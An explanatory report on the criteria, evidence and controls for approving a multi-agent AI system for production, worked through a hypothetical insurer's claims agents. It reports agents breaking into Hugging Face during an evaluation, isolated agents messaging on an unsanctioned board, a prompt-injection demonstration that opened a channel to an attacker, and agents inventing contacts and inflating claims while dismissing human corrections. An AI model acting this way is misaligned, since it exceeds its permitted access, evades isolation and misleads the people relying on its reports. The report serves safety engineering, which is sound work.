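# Approving multi-agent AI systems for production: criteria, evidence and enforcement

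## What it means to approve a multi-agent system for production

An AI agent is a language model in software that lets it plan, act through tools, observe the result and repeat. The tools might be a web search, a customer database or a payment service. A multi-agent system is two or more agents connected so that one's actions can depend on another's. Companies use such systems for work that employees used to pass to one another. Before a system touches real customers or money, somebody has to decide whether to allow it.

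A hypothetical insurer receives 2,000 claims a day and wants five agents to handle them. A coordinating agent divides up each claim, assigns the parts and collects the results. An intake agent turns the customer's form and photographs into a claim record, an assessment agent works out what the policy covers, a fraud-check agent looks for signs of fraud, and a payment agent pays the claim. Any channel through which one agent can affect another counts as a link. This includes the claim record as well as messages. If the intake agent enters the wrong date of loss, the assessment agent uses that date even though the two agents never message each other.

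Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes seven agents that have worked on claims for spoiled food in Australia since July 2025. They check coverage, weather and signs of fraud, and calculate a payout on claims of up to 500 Australian dollars. An employee makes every payment decision. The company reports an 80% cut in processing time but gives no error rates.

The vocabulary is looser than these definitions suggest. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), says there is no consensus on what an agent is. It lists the usual components (a model, instructions, memory, tools, controls, logs) and distinguishes what an agent can do, which depends on its tools and permissions, from its autonomy, which is how far it may choose its own steps. It also describes three common ways to arrange several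 agents: in sequence, under a supervising agent, or as a "swarm" whose members work at the same time and hand over to one another as needed. The insurer's design uses a supervising agent. According to IMDA, none of the three is right for every task, so whoever approves a system has to examine its particular arrangement.

That arrangement is the system's architecture, which consists of the agents and their models, roles, tools, permissions, links and rules of interaction. Promotion means moving a system from one environment to the next. Here, the system moves from testing, where the payment agent pays into a dummy account, to production, where its payments are real. An architecture is admissible if it meets every condition for that move, called the admissibility criteria. Admissibility is a yes-or-no property, even though risk comes in degrees, because a system is either promoted or not.

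Approval also applies to only one architecture in one use. If the insurer swaps the model behind the assessment agent, or lets the fraud-check agent edit claim records, it has a different architecture, which may not be good enough. Similarly, a design that is good enough for spoiled-food claims, with a low payout limit and a human check at the end, has not yet been shown to be good enough for house-fire claims. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with the cyber security agencies of the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises organisations to use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. An insurer that follows this advice would first have to argue that paying claims is such a task.

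The meaning of "admissibility" varies between papers. *Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) applies it to single actions at the moment of execution, while *ADMITBench* (2026) applies it to single recommendations that a language model makes in an industrial plant. There is no standard list of criteria for whole architectures. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2025 report for Australia's Gradient Institute, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues found emerging principles but no established standards or mature practices. Ten months later, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners still called the relevant standards immature.

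### Three decisions that are easy to confuse

The developer decides whether to release a model. It can test the model's knowledge, refusals and general ability to use tools, but it cannot test the insurer's claim record or payment permissions. IMDA makes a related distinction between the responsibilities of platform providers and those of the firms that build systems on the platforms.

The organisation that will run a multi-agent system decides whether to approve it for production, and that decision covers the assembled architecture. For instance, an insurer's design determines whether its five agents all run on the same model. If they do, the insurer can't infer from that model's good safety record what happens when five copies of it check each other's work.

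While a multi-agent system runs, software decides thousands of times a day whether to permit a single action, such as the payment agent paying a particular claim. These controls are valuable but limited. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) acknowledges that its design blocks unauthorised actions but does not improve an agent's judgement. If an assessment agent overpays every water-damage claim by a permissible amount, the controls will not stop it. Actions that are valid individually can also add up to unacceptable conduct. Fernandez showed this with 500 transfer requests, each valid on its own. A checker that looked at each request in isolation approved all of them, while one that kept a history let only two through without escalation.

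### Why approving the agents does not approve the system

The insurer's five agents could each pass when tested alone and still be unsafe together. Reid and colleagues write that "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents". Interaction changes how often familiar failures occur and creates failures that a lone agent cannot have.

Their clearest example is a hypothetical manufacturer whose forecasting agent misreads a bar chart and reports demand of 105,000 units instead of 10,500. The procurement agent orders materials for 105,000 units, the planning agent rearranges the factory, and the logistics agent books trucks and warehouses in three states. The last three agents did their jobs correctly with the figures they had, and testing each of them alone with correct input would have found nothing wrong. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a similar hypothetical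 failure involving planning, retrieval and execution agents, in which the damage comes "not from a single bug" but from the way the parts connect. These examples explain how such failures can happen, but they don't measure how often they do.

Reid and colleagues name six failure modes for systems whose agents all belong to one organisation. Cascading reliability failures start when one agent makes an unexpected error and the agents after it accept the error and build on it. Inter-agent communication failures occur when information is lost or misread between agents. For example, one agent reports that a substation is "stable", meaning no longer about to fail, and another announces that the power is back. Monoculture collapse happens when agents built on the same or similar models fail on the same input, so that their agreement looks like confirmation. Conformity bias leads agents to adopt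 and reinforce another agent's mistake instead of checking it. Deficient theory of mind leads an agent to act on wrong assumptions about other agents' information, goals or future actions. Mixed motive dynamics arise when each agent pursues its own target in a reasonable way but the organisation as a whole ends up worse off.

The list was not meant to be complete, and it emphasises incompetence because its authors judged in 2025 that this was the source of most organisational risk. That emphasis is now somewhat dated. *Worse Together* (2026) found that giving each user a separate agent can itself create coordination problems. It also cites the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by agents that were competently pursuing a shared security task. Research on group behaviour also gives little reason to expect that better agents will solve the problem. In *Stop Reducing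 Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment*, Hu, Dong and colleagues (2025) describe how agents adopt a false statement from one agent and reinforce it through repetition, and they cite work in which adding more capable agents made the group's results worse.

Software engineers knew long before language models that components can each pass validation and then clash when combined. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) traces this problem to research from the 1990s. The proofs for AI agents are recent and simple enough to follow.

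Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, treats a system as a set of capabilities plus rules for what they unlock. Write cl(A) for everything reachable from a set of capabilities A when one applies the rules until nothing new appears. Let there be a single rule: u₁ and u₂ together unlock f, which is forbidden. Then

cl({u₁}) = {u₁}, cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, but cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}.

An agent that holds only u₁ passes inspection, and so does an agent that holds only u₂, but together they can produce the forbidden result. In the claims system, u₁ could be the intake agent's power to change the bank account in a claim record, and u₂ the payment agent's power to pay whatever account the record holds. Neither agent can divert money alone, but if someone gets a forged letter past the intake agent, the two together can send that person the money.

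Spera, who has a provisional patent on a checking method based on this framework, acknowledges that security researchers have studied the phenomenon for decades. He found that 42.6% of the tool-using task records he took from public benchmarks contained a step that needed several prerequisites at once. The structure is therefore common, but the count does not measure how often it leads to harm.

Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, go further and rule out any list of approved agents that would settle the safety of the systems built from them. Their construction uses two senders and two receivers, all harmless alone. Sender 1 only ever sends the number 1, and sender 2 only the number 2. Receiver 1 does something dangerous if it receives a 1 and otherwise stops, and receiver 2 does the same with a 2. Suppose a pair is safe exactly when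 both its members are on the list. Sender 1 is safe with receiver 2, and sender 2 is safe with receiver 1, so all four must be on the list. But sender 1 and receiver 1 are dangerous together, so no such list can exist.

These results are existence proofs that use agents built for the purpose, so they don't show that any particular system is unsafe. They do show that approving every agent is not enough to approve the system. Approval has to judge the whole system instead, which Franco and Gershenson show can be treated as a single bigger agent. But if each agent can be in at most N states, five agents can be in up to N⁵ combinations of states, so nobody will check them all, and approval will rest on samples and design limits.

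### When checking the parts may be enough

The best argument for checking components is that it requires less testing. Checking five agents individually takes five sets of tests, while checking every combination would mean covering 26 groups of two or more. A team can also reuse a tested component in several systems and, after a change, retest only that part. Component checks are necessary anyway because, as Reid and colleagues point out, every multi-agent system remains exposed to the failures of its single agents. They add that combining agents sometimes helps, because several agents that vote on an answer can correct one another's errors.

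The argument is stronger when the agents only pass work forward through fixed stages. Each agent then receives work from one source and passes it to one recipient, nothing loops back, and a claims system with five stages has four links to examine. In the most rigid case, ordinary software fixes every step of a pipeline and calls a language model at set points. Reid and colleagues don't count these pipelines as agents, but they warn that errors still cascade through them.

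The warning matters because forward-only order does not by itself make a system safe. Information moved strictly forward in both the manufacturer's disaster and the exchange between sender 1 and receiver 1. Testing the dangerous receiver with every message it could get would have exposed the problem, but such a test is feasible only if the handoff has a few fixed fields with a limited range of values. If the handoff is that limited, and each stage has also been tested on plausible wrong outputs from the stage before it, approving the parts comes close to approving the whole system.

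Even then, monitoring each agent separately leaves one gap. Franco and Gershenson construct a pair of agents in which neither requests anything dangerous, whatever message it receives, but one finishes a computation that the other began and the combined result is dangerous. A monitor on either agent covers only half of the computation. The bank-account example is similar, since changing an account and paying a claim are both routine. Somebody has to review the agents' permissions together, which takes little work for a short pipeline but is already a check on the system as a whole.

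The insurer's design doesn't qualify for the less demanding route. Its coordinating agent chooses the order of work and can send a claim back for reassessment after the fraud check, and the shared record lets agents affect one another outside any planned sequence. The insurer therefore has to judge the assembled system. It records the architecture, defines the system's boundary, and sets requirements for communication, roles and delegated authority, and monitoring and shutdown. It then tests the assembled system in stages, combines the results into a verdict, and enforces that verdict through the release process.

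## Recording the architecture and setting its boundary

The insurer's approver needs a written record of the system before judging it. The record should let someone who did not build the system work out what each agent can do and what can influence it. No standard format exists. Härer (2025), in *Specification and Evaluation of Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, called the specification of such systems "still not well understood" and proposed a machine-readable schema. It has four parts: the types of agent, the functions they can call, the settings that turn a type into a running agent, and the settings of the language models. Härer tried it on ten quiz questions and eight server and network tasks. These tests show that software can run such a specification, but not that the format suits a large business system. An approver also needs to know who is responsible for each agent.

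### What to write down about each agent

Each entry starts with the exact model version, the agent's job and the full text of its standing instructions. The instructions matter because, as IMDA points out, an agent that follows a detailed procedure makes fewer decisions than one that uses its own judgement.

Tools and permissions take more care to record. "Has access to the claims database" is too vague, because an agent that reads payout amounts is much less dangerous than one that changes them. IMDA therefore distinguishes read access from write access, and tools confined to an isolated test area from those that reach internal or external systems. An agent that operates a computer through its screen and browser needs a longer entry that lists its accounts, since it can do almost anything a person could do with them. The Australian Signals Directorate cites a calendar bot that can read everyone's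 meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox as examples of excessive access. A reviewer can spot such excess if the record lists each permission next to the task that needs it.

An agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. Its owner is the named employee who answers for its configuration and behaviour. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes how organisations can lose track of principals when several people's agents share one service account, or when one agent serves many people without logging whose task it was doing. Every agent therefore needs its own account, and an agent with several principals needs a log entry naming the principal for each task.

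The last field states whether the agent may create other agents. *Making Sense of AI Agents Hype* (Su, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 138 practitioner talks and found designs that create or reorganise sub-agents while the system runs. Talks are a poor guide to how common these designs are, but they show that a fixed list of agents can be out of date within minutes. The record should therefore state which types of agent each agent may create, their permissions, their maximum number and how long they may run. Extra copies of an agent count too, because each has its own context and can act differently from the others.

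In the claims system, the insurer is the principal of all five agents, and all five can read the claim record. A short version of the record looks like this:

| Agent | Model | Also reads | Can change or do | Owner | May create agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating | A | Results from the other agents | Assign work, return a claim for reassessment, set claim status | Head of claims | Up to 10 extra assessment agents |
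| Intake | A | Customer's form, photographs and letters | Enter or change customer details, bank account and facts of the loss | Intake manager | No |
| Assessment | A | Policy wording, repair quotes | Set the payout amount, email repair shops | Assessment manager | No |
| Fraud check | B | Past claims | Report to the coordinating agent | Head of fraud | No |
| Payment | A | Payment confirmations | Pay claims, mark them as paid | Finance manager | No |

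The full record would add the instructions and exact model versions, and a content digest can later identify the version that the insurer approved.

### Finding links that are not on the diagram

The insurer's diagram has four lines, one from the coordinating agent to each of the others. The claim record creates many more links. If agent *a* can change something that agent *b* can read, *a* can affect *b*. Four of the agents can change the claim record and all five can read it, so each of the four can affect four others. That makes 16 of the 20 possible one-way links. Letting the fraud-check agent edit the record would add the other four.

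The same count works for any shared folder, calendar, code repository or memory. Starting from the shared resource works best, because an agent's developer usually knows what the agent reads but may not know who else writes there. Suppose the policy wording is in a shared folder and an employee's writing assistant shortens an exclusion clause. The assessment agent will apply the shortened clause to the next claim, although nobody designed a link between the two agents and the writing assistant is not part of the claims project.

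A shared file caused a failure in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several AI companies share a digital workspace. Reid and colleagues report that four agents were organising an event there in mid-2025 when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. It asked another agent to look up the list, and that agent created an empty file whose name suggested a real mailing list. Agents that came across the file took it as proof that the list existed. They searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

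Some links carry no information. If the five agents share one daily allowance of calls to an outside service, a busy fraud-check agent can use it up and stop the assessment agent from working. Other links appear only when an agent uses them, as with the registries Su and colleagues describe, in which agents look up one another's functions at runtime. An attacker can also add a link. In a demonstration that Reid and colleagues cite, researchers at the security company Zenity Labs planted instructions that made an agent open a new chat connection and take messages from an attacker's bot. The record should therefore list the outside connections each agent may open, and the system should block all others.

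A list based on permissions includes unused links and misses any resource that nobody thought to list. A week of traffic logs may miss a link that the agents use once a month. The insurer should compare the two and investigate any traffic that has no matching entry in the record. It should also check more than one orchestration platform, the software that coordinates agents, because an inventory from one would probably miss agents on the others. Plumb (2026), in *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending*, reports that the median enterprise in a VentureBeat survey ran three such platforms.

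This search has to continue after release. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical procurement agent whose permissions an organisation reviews only once, at the start. Other agents gradually come to rely on its output, so when an attacker takes over a minor tool it uses, the damage extends well beyond the system the organisation reviewed.

### Who governs the agents at each end

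The natural boundary of the system includes everything the organisation can change or stop on its own authority. The record must also cover whatever is at the other end of each link that crosses the boundary. In an August 2026 report for Australia's AI Safety Institute, which follows up their 2025 work, Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the least governance that any two interacting agents share.

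Under singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent. It sets their goals and permissions, controls the channels between them, and can test or stop the whole system without asking anyone. Renting a model from a vendor doesn't change the tier, because the organisation and the vendor then run one agent together.

In federated governance, several organisations connect their agents under common rules, which they negotiate or accept from a platform. Each organisation controls only its own agents, so shared message formats, joint tests, common logs and dispute procedures depend on the agreement. Divisions of one company can count as separate organisations if none has authority over another's agents.

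In open environments, agents meet counterparties with which they share no enforceable rules. The deploying organisation still decides what its own agents may do, whom they may deal with and how much they may commit, but it controls little else. Reid and colleagues advise it to assume that any counterparty may be hostile. It can restrict its agents to a narrow set of actions, or give them more freedom and rely on voluntary standards for identity and reputation, although the infrastructure for these is mostly immature.

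The tier depends on who the system interacts with, not on the business task. Claims processing, for example, appears in all three of the report's tiers. An internal claims pipeline is singular, Allianz's Nemo claims agents are an example of the federated tier, and a system that processes documents from customers can be open, because a customer's agent may have written them.

This is why Reid and colleagues warn that organisations may wrongly place a system built to deal with people in the singular tier. A customer might now use an AI browser, or a supplier might answer through an agent. Offering agents a separate entrance does not solve the problem, because nobody can force an agent to use it, and capable agents increasingly defeat the puzzles websites use to identify humans.

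### When a repair shop starts using an agent

Suppose the assessment agent emails repair shops for quotes, their staff reply, and customers fill in their own forms. The insurer then governs every agent in the system, so the system belongs in the singular tier.

When a shop connects its mailbox to an agent, the insurer's models, code and permissions don't change, but the system gains a sixth agent that the insurer can't inspect, test or stop. The system is now federated if the shop belongs to the insurer's repair network and its contract has rules for agents, or open if the customer chose the shop and it has no agreement with the insurer. The classification is harder if an older contract covers repairs but doesn't mention agents. The insurer could use that contract to dispute a bad invoice, but it has no agreed message format or right to test the shop's agent, so it would be prudent to treat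 the link as open until the two companies amend the contract.

The change can cause trouble even if both agents work as their owners intended. The assessment agent might tell the shop that a quote is "authorised", meaning that the policy covers the amount. The shop's agent might take this as an instruction to begin work and order the parts. Reid and colleagues give "authorised" as an example of a term that two organisations may understand differently even when their agents exchange forms with fixed fields. The insurer can correct its own claim record afterwards, but it cannot cancel the shop's order.

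The insurer may not notice the shop's new agent. Replies within seconds at three in the morning would be a clue, but an agent can also answer slowly. It is safer to record every outside channel as a possible link to an agent and to set the tier on that basis before release. The insurer can also make the link less dangerous by asking shops to enter prices, parts and dates in a web form instead of writing emails. The shop's agent would still be outside the insurer's control, but it would have far fewer ways to influence the assessment.

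### How common connected agents are

Designs like the insurer's were still unusual in mid-2026. Reid and colleagues consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent startups, and found that organisations often had several agents but rarely designed them to work together. They had yet to see an organisation deliberately connect different agents across several business functions through explicit protocols. The main exception was coding tools that start worker agents for parts of a task. In some customer-facing systems, a routing agent passed a query to a specialist, but often only one agent was active at a time and it received the whole original context. Reid and colleagues thank ten people for these consultations, so the findings illustrate current practice but don't measure how common it is.

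Surveys suggest that a minority of organisations, though not a negligible one, use connected agents. In a survey of 501 leaders in the United States by the consultancy Deloitte between April and June 2026, 15% said that their organisations had reached "scaled, orchestrated, multi-agent adoption". All respondents worked at organisations that were at least piloting agents, so the share among all companies is probably lower. Deloitte adds that many of these deployments were in low-risk, low-return applications. Only 25% of respondents expected agents to coordinate across functions within two years, though 58% expected it within four. In a Tata Consultancy Services survey of more than 1,300 executives in 25 countries, 9% said their companies had agents that could safely coordinate work across business applications, according to Sostav's *Только 10% компаний разрешают ИИ-агентам принимать решения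 без участия человека*, a Russian trade-press report.

Multi-agent workflows may be spreading fast. Trent (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems and Orchestration*, cites usage data from the software company Databricks in which they rose by 327% in four months, but without a starting level this doesn't show how common they became. Deloitte's fieldwork overlaps with the period of the consultations, so it can't show that practice has changed since then. For now, "rare" remains the best description of deliberate connections across business functions.

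An insurer that builds such a system will find few comparable ones to learn from. Unplanned links between agents are a more widespread concern. Reid and colleagues note that employees' productivity agents can already interact through shared documents, calendars and code, so a company can have a multi-agent system without having decided to build one.

### How much strictness the system needs

The record also shows how much damage a failure could do, which should determine how strict the later requirements are. IMDA assesses risk by the scope and reversibility of an agent's actions and by how independently the agent acts. Reid and colleagues deliberately prescribe no particular controls, because the same failure can justify very different ones in different deployments. The insurer has to set its own thresholds, and can do so with three questions about every action in the record.

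The first is possible harm, the worst result the action could plausibly have. A wrong claim status causes delay, while a wrong refusal can leave a family without money for repairs. The second is reversibility, which depends on whether the insurer can undo the action alone. The insurer can correct a payout amount until it sends the payment. After that, it needs the recipient's cooperation or a legal claim, and either takes far longer than the payment did.

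Reach is the number of cases an error affects before somebody stops it. Suppose the system handles 2,000 claims a day and the assessment agent misreads a clause that matters in 5% of them. If nobody notices for three days, the error affects 2,000 × 0.05 × 3 = 300 claims. Extra copies of the agent would probably misread the clause in the same way.

The insurer should ask these questions about an action's consequences further along the links as well as about the action itself. An employee can correct a false bank account in the claim record in seconds, but the correction comes too late if the payment agent has already paid that account. Changing the account therefore needs controls as strict as those on the payment. If the insurer holds every payment to a recently changed account for two days and confirms the change with the customer, it can undo a false change before the money is sent, and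 the controls at intake can be lighter.

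## Requirements for communication between agents

The record lists every link in the claims system. For each link, the insurer has to decide whether it should exist, what messages it may carry, and how to handle messages that are unusable or wrong.

Many failures of multi-agent systems come from miscoordination between agents. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,642 records of runs from seven popular frameworks, the software kits that developers use to connect agents. They sorted the failures into 14 types. Six of these involved miscoordination, such as agents misunderstanding each other or working from different versions of the facts, and together accounted for about 32% of the failures. The others came from poor system design, such as vague roles, and from weak checking of results. The 32% is a share of failures, so it doesn't show how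 often a system fails. The frameworks were also general-purpose, not company systems with real customers.

### Who may reach whom

In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next, so five agents have four links. A star also has four, one from the coordinating agent to each of the others. In a full mesh, every agent can reach every other, so n agents have n(n − 1)/2 links, or 10 for five agents. (These are the 20 one-way links from the record, with each pair counted once.) If the coordinating agent creates all 10 of the extra assessment agents it is allowed, the system has 15 agents, with 14 links in a star or 105 in a full mesh.

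A chain is the easiest arrangement to trace, but an early mistake passes through every later stage. A star provides one place to check each result, but a mistake or backlog at the centre affects everything. A mesh lets any agent question any other, but this provides less protection than it seems to. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites research in which agents debated until they agreed, and the pressure to agree sometimes suppressed a correct minority view.

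A shared folder can undo any of these choices. If the insurer builds a strict star but lets all five agents write to one folder, each agent can leave a file there for any of the others, so all 10 pairs are connected again. The claim record has nearly the same effect. Its 16 one-way links connect every pair in at least one direction, so the system is in practice a mesh in which some links run only one way, even though the insurer's diagram shows a star.

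The insurer can fix much of this by setting permissions for each field instead of for the whole record. The payment agent needs the approved amount and the bank account, but not the description of the loss. The assessment agent needs the description but not the bank account. Only the coordinating agent needs to see that a claim has been paid. Some links then disappear, and the others carry a few known values instead of everything in the record.

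For the first decision, every link between agents, including those through shared storage, must have a written purpose and a direction, and software must block all other links. The insurer needs a reviewer to test this by trying the forbidden routes in the test environment, because reading the configuration is not enough. After OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent investigators to OpenAI's offices to reconstruct what had happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board.

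### Whether several agents do better than one

The most careful comparison of these patterns is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which tested a single agent against four kinds of team. In the first, the agents worked independently and a program joined their answers without comparing them. The second was a star, and the third was a mesh whose members debated. The fourth was a hybrid, a star with some direct links between the outer agents. The study covered 260 combinations of these arrangements with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of test tasks. The tools, instructions and total computing budget stayed the same, so differences in results should come from the arrangement.

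| Arrangement | Average success | Average turns per task | Financial analysis, relative to one agent | Minecraft crafting, relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | – | – |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 11.4 | +57% | −70.0% |
| Star | 46.3% | 27.7 | +80.8% | −50.3% |
| Mesh | 47.7% | 26.1 | +74.5% | −41.5% |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | +73.1% | −39.1% |

Across all tasks and arrangements, teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent on average, but results varied greatly. Teams suited financial analysis because one agent can read regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations. Crafting an object in the game Minecraft is harder to divide, and a single agent did it in three steps by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and making the object. A team had one agent find the recipe and another check an inventory that everyone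 could already see, and used up its budget on messages. All four kinds of team also did 2% to 15% worse than a single agent at fixing real software bugs.

Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, a mesh 7.8 times and a star 4.4 times. These numbers estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused, based on the amount of text in the run records. The independent teams failed 63.0% of tasks and the single agents 53.4%, so the teams failed about 1.2 times as many tasks, not 17 times as many. Once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams, the amplification figure had no significant relationship with success.

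A narrower result supports the star better. Agents sometimes fail to use a fact that the system has already established, such as a policy limit found two steps earlier. Kim and colleagues found that this error occurred at a rate of 15.8% to 25.2% in their baseline and 8.3% in the star, where the coordinating agent collected everything. Coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, occurred at a rate of 12.4% in the hybrid, compared with 1.8% in the star and 3.2% in the mesh. The hybrid's rate should concern the insurer because its star with a shared record resembles the hybrid, although the agents in the experiment used direct messages. This is another reason to restrict who sees which field.

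Kim and colleagues also suggest, as a rule of thumb, that extra agents tend not to help on tasks where one agent already succeeds more than about 45% of the time. In a further check, the rule fitted 94% of 16 combinations of model and test. The statistical term behind it was weaker, and lost significance when they allowed for having only six sets of tasks. Their formula picked the best arrangement of agents for 87% of the combinations they had held back, but it predicted success rates poorly on unfamiliar kinds of task, so the insurer can't rely on it to choose an arrangement for claims. The models in the study are also well behind those of late 2026. If the rule holds, better models strengthen the case for a single agent, because they pass 45% on more tasks.

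Later work points in a similar direction without repeating the experiment. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer* cites a 2026 study in which single agents with the same tools and information often matched or beat teams at much lower cost. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) had teams of different sizes build web applications and found that each agent processed the least text in teams of about eight. In larger teams, coordination added more text than the extra agents saved. This measures efficiency, not whether the applications worked. Kim and colleagues tested teams of up to nine agents and found that one older Google model did best with seven, while a stronger model peaked with fewer when its agents worked as a mesh.

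The insurer should therefore run the same sample of claims through its five agents, through one agent with all the tools, and through an ordinary program that calls a language model at fixed points. If the five agents are no more accurate, the insurer needs another reason to use them. One may be that a single agent could both change a bank account and pay into it. Separate agents don't remove the danger of the forged letter, but they leave a point between the two steps where software or an employee can check the change. The experiments measured task success, so they can't show how much this separation is worth.

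### What a handoff must contain

A handoff passes a task or a result from one agent to another. Agents can do this in ordinary prose. For example, the intake agent might write, "Burst pipe in the kitchen, customer asks for about $6,000, photos attached." The message is clear but omits the date of loss. If the policy began last Tuesday, whether the insurer owes anything depends on that date. The assessment agent may ask for it, or it may assume that the pipe burst on the day the customer wrote.

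In a structured handoff, the message has fixed fields that software can check. For this claim, they might be the claim number, policy number, date of loss, cause, amount claimed, supporting documents and open questions. The intake agent fills in the fields it can but leaves the date empty because the customer didn't give one. Before the assessment agent receives the message, a small conventional program compares it with a schema, which is a list of the required fields and the values each may take. The program finds that the amount is a number and the policy exists, but the date is missing, so it returns the message with an error that names the field. The intake agent rechecks the form and the letters, finds no date, and asks the customer. The assessment agent does not start until the program has accepted a complete message.

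The schema must also let the agent enter "unknown". If the program accepts only a date, an agent that doesn't have one may make one up to pass the check and finish its task. "Unknown" should lead to a defined next step, such as asking the customer, and should never count as a complete answer.

Alenezi (2026), in *From Prompt–Response to Goal-Directed Systems*, recommends the same discipline for the tools that agents use. Each tool should have a "typed contract" that sets out its inputs, outputs and preconditions. A precondition for the assessment agent might be that the date of loss is no later than today. Alenezi expects agents to develop as web services did, through shared protocols and contracts. Alenezi argues this from engineering experience, supported by a review of vendors' documents, and doesn't measure how much contracts help.

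*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) measured the effect of structured communication in a chain of three agents. A planner proposed an answer, an executor saw the proposal and worked through the problem, and a critic reviewed the result. In the simple version, each agent passed on the question and its current answer. In the structured version, software validated each agent's output and passed it on in a consistent format. Barrak tested eight combinations of three models on 673 multiple-choice questions about programming, logic and general exam subjects.

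The structured version did better in 17 of the 24 comparisons, worse in five and the same in two. The largest gain was on the programming questions, where three copies of Anthropic's Claude went from 61.4% to 97.6% correct. The largest loss was 2.3 points. Barrak attributes the losses to strict handoffs, which gave later agents less freedom. On the logic questions, no combination gained more than four points. The structured version appears to have shown the critic both earlier answers instead of only the latest, so part of the improvement may come from the extra information rather than the format.

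Barrak's study also supports trying a single agent first. A structured chain of three copies of the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, beat a single copy by about one point at most, and didn't beat it at all on the programming questions. Structure made weak chains much better, but the structured chains cost about two to three times as much as simple single-model set-ups and took far longer to answer.

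Required formats can also cause failures. *MASLab* (2025), a collection of multi-agent methods in one code base, analyzes one framework's failures with a small Qwen model. Depending on the test, 22% to 57% of them occurred because the model did not produce the required format. Larger and newer models probably make this mistake less often, but the insurer should measure how often valid claims get stuck on a format error before it adds more required fields.

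The criterion for the second decision is that every handoff that can affect a payment or a customer's entitlement has a schema with required fields, permitted values and an explicit "unknown", and that conventional software enforces this schema. A reviewer can test enforcement by taking a valid message, emptying one required field at a time, and confirming that the program stops each version. A schema is not enough for a field such as "approved by manager", because anyone who can fill it in can appear to grant permission. Whether a message carries authority is a separate requirement that belongs under roles and delegation.

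### When a complete message is false

Suppose the customer's letter gives 21 March as the date of loss and the intake agent enters 12 March. The record passes the format check because the field is filled in and the date is valid. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, found that faulty runs often finish without a clear error signal. The insurer could therefore make many wrong decisions from thousands of well-formed records without receiving an alert.

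In the AI Village, four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists over two weeks, according to *What Do We Tell the Humans?* by AI Digest, which runs the Village. Most of the addresses were invented, and only a few dozen messages reached a person. A program that checks for a name, an "@" sign and a domain would have accepted the invented addresses because they had the same form as real ones.

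The contact list that o3 invented there shows how one agent's invention can become a shared belief. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes what appears to be the same episode, but mentions a one-day search instead of a four-day one. When people told the agents that the document did not exist, the agents interpreted the correction as gaslighting. Their logs contained a long search and much discussion of the document, but the agents had produced all of those entries themselves, so the entries proved only that a search had taken place. One of the agents later wrote a history of the Village that presents the episode as the moment when the group chose to trust its collective experience.

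In another of Kozobarich's cases, the agents inflated a real fact. They offered Heifer International, a charity, a tool they had built for checking eligibility for benefits, and received a polite and probably automated rejection. The agents recorded the reply as evidence that the tool was useful and saved this in memory for use in later messages. By the end of the project, they were telling people that Heifer's teams used the tool to check more than 100 million possible beneficiaries. The rejection email would have disproved the claim at any point, but the agents were working from summaries. Kozobarich notes that repeated summaries tend to preserve a conclusion and drop the doubts that came with it.

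This suggests that every important fact should have an additional field pointing to a source outside the agents. For the date of loss, the source could be the customer's letter or a plumber's invoice, which a second agent or a program can then open to compare the dates. Another agent's summary should not count, however many agents repeat it. Two checks are worth more than one only if they use different evidence. Kozobarich cites a related failure from the *Agents of Chaos* study, in which two agents relied on the same possibly compromised sign of someone's identity and treated their agreement as independent confirmation.

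The insurer should put the strictest of these checks at the start of the process. In Barrak's chains, most of the errors that survived to the end began with the planner. Later agents corrected wrong answers more often than they spoiled correct ones, but both were rare, with repair rates of 1.3% to 10.0% and harm rates of 0.25% to 1.9%. The insurer's equivalent of the planner is the intake agent, whose facts determine what the assessment agent looks up, what the fraud-check agent compares and how much the payment agent pays. An hour spent verifying dates of loss will therefore probably prevent more errors than an hour spent on a final reviewer.

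Human corrections also need a different route from ordinary messages. If an employee tells the agents in a message that the loss happened on 21 March, they may weigh that message against their own notes. The employee should be able to change the date field directly and lock it so that no agent can change it back.

### Warnings that have no field

Fixed fields cover only the problems the designer expected. Suppose a customer sends a photograph of a badly sagging kitchen ceiling and writes that her children sleep in the room above. The date, cause and amount are all in order. The intake agent may recognise the danger, but if none of its fields accepts a warning, the assessment agent will receive a routine claim for water damage.

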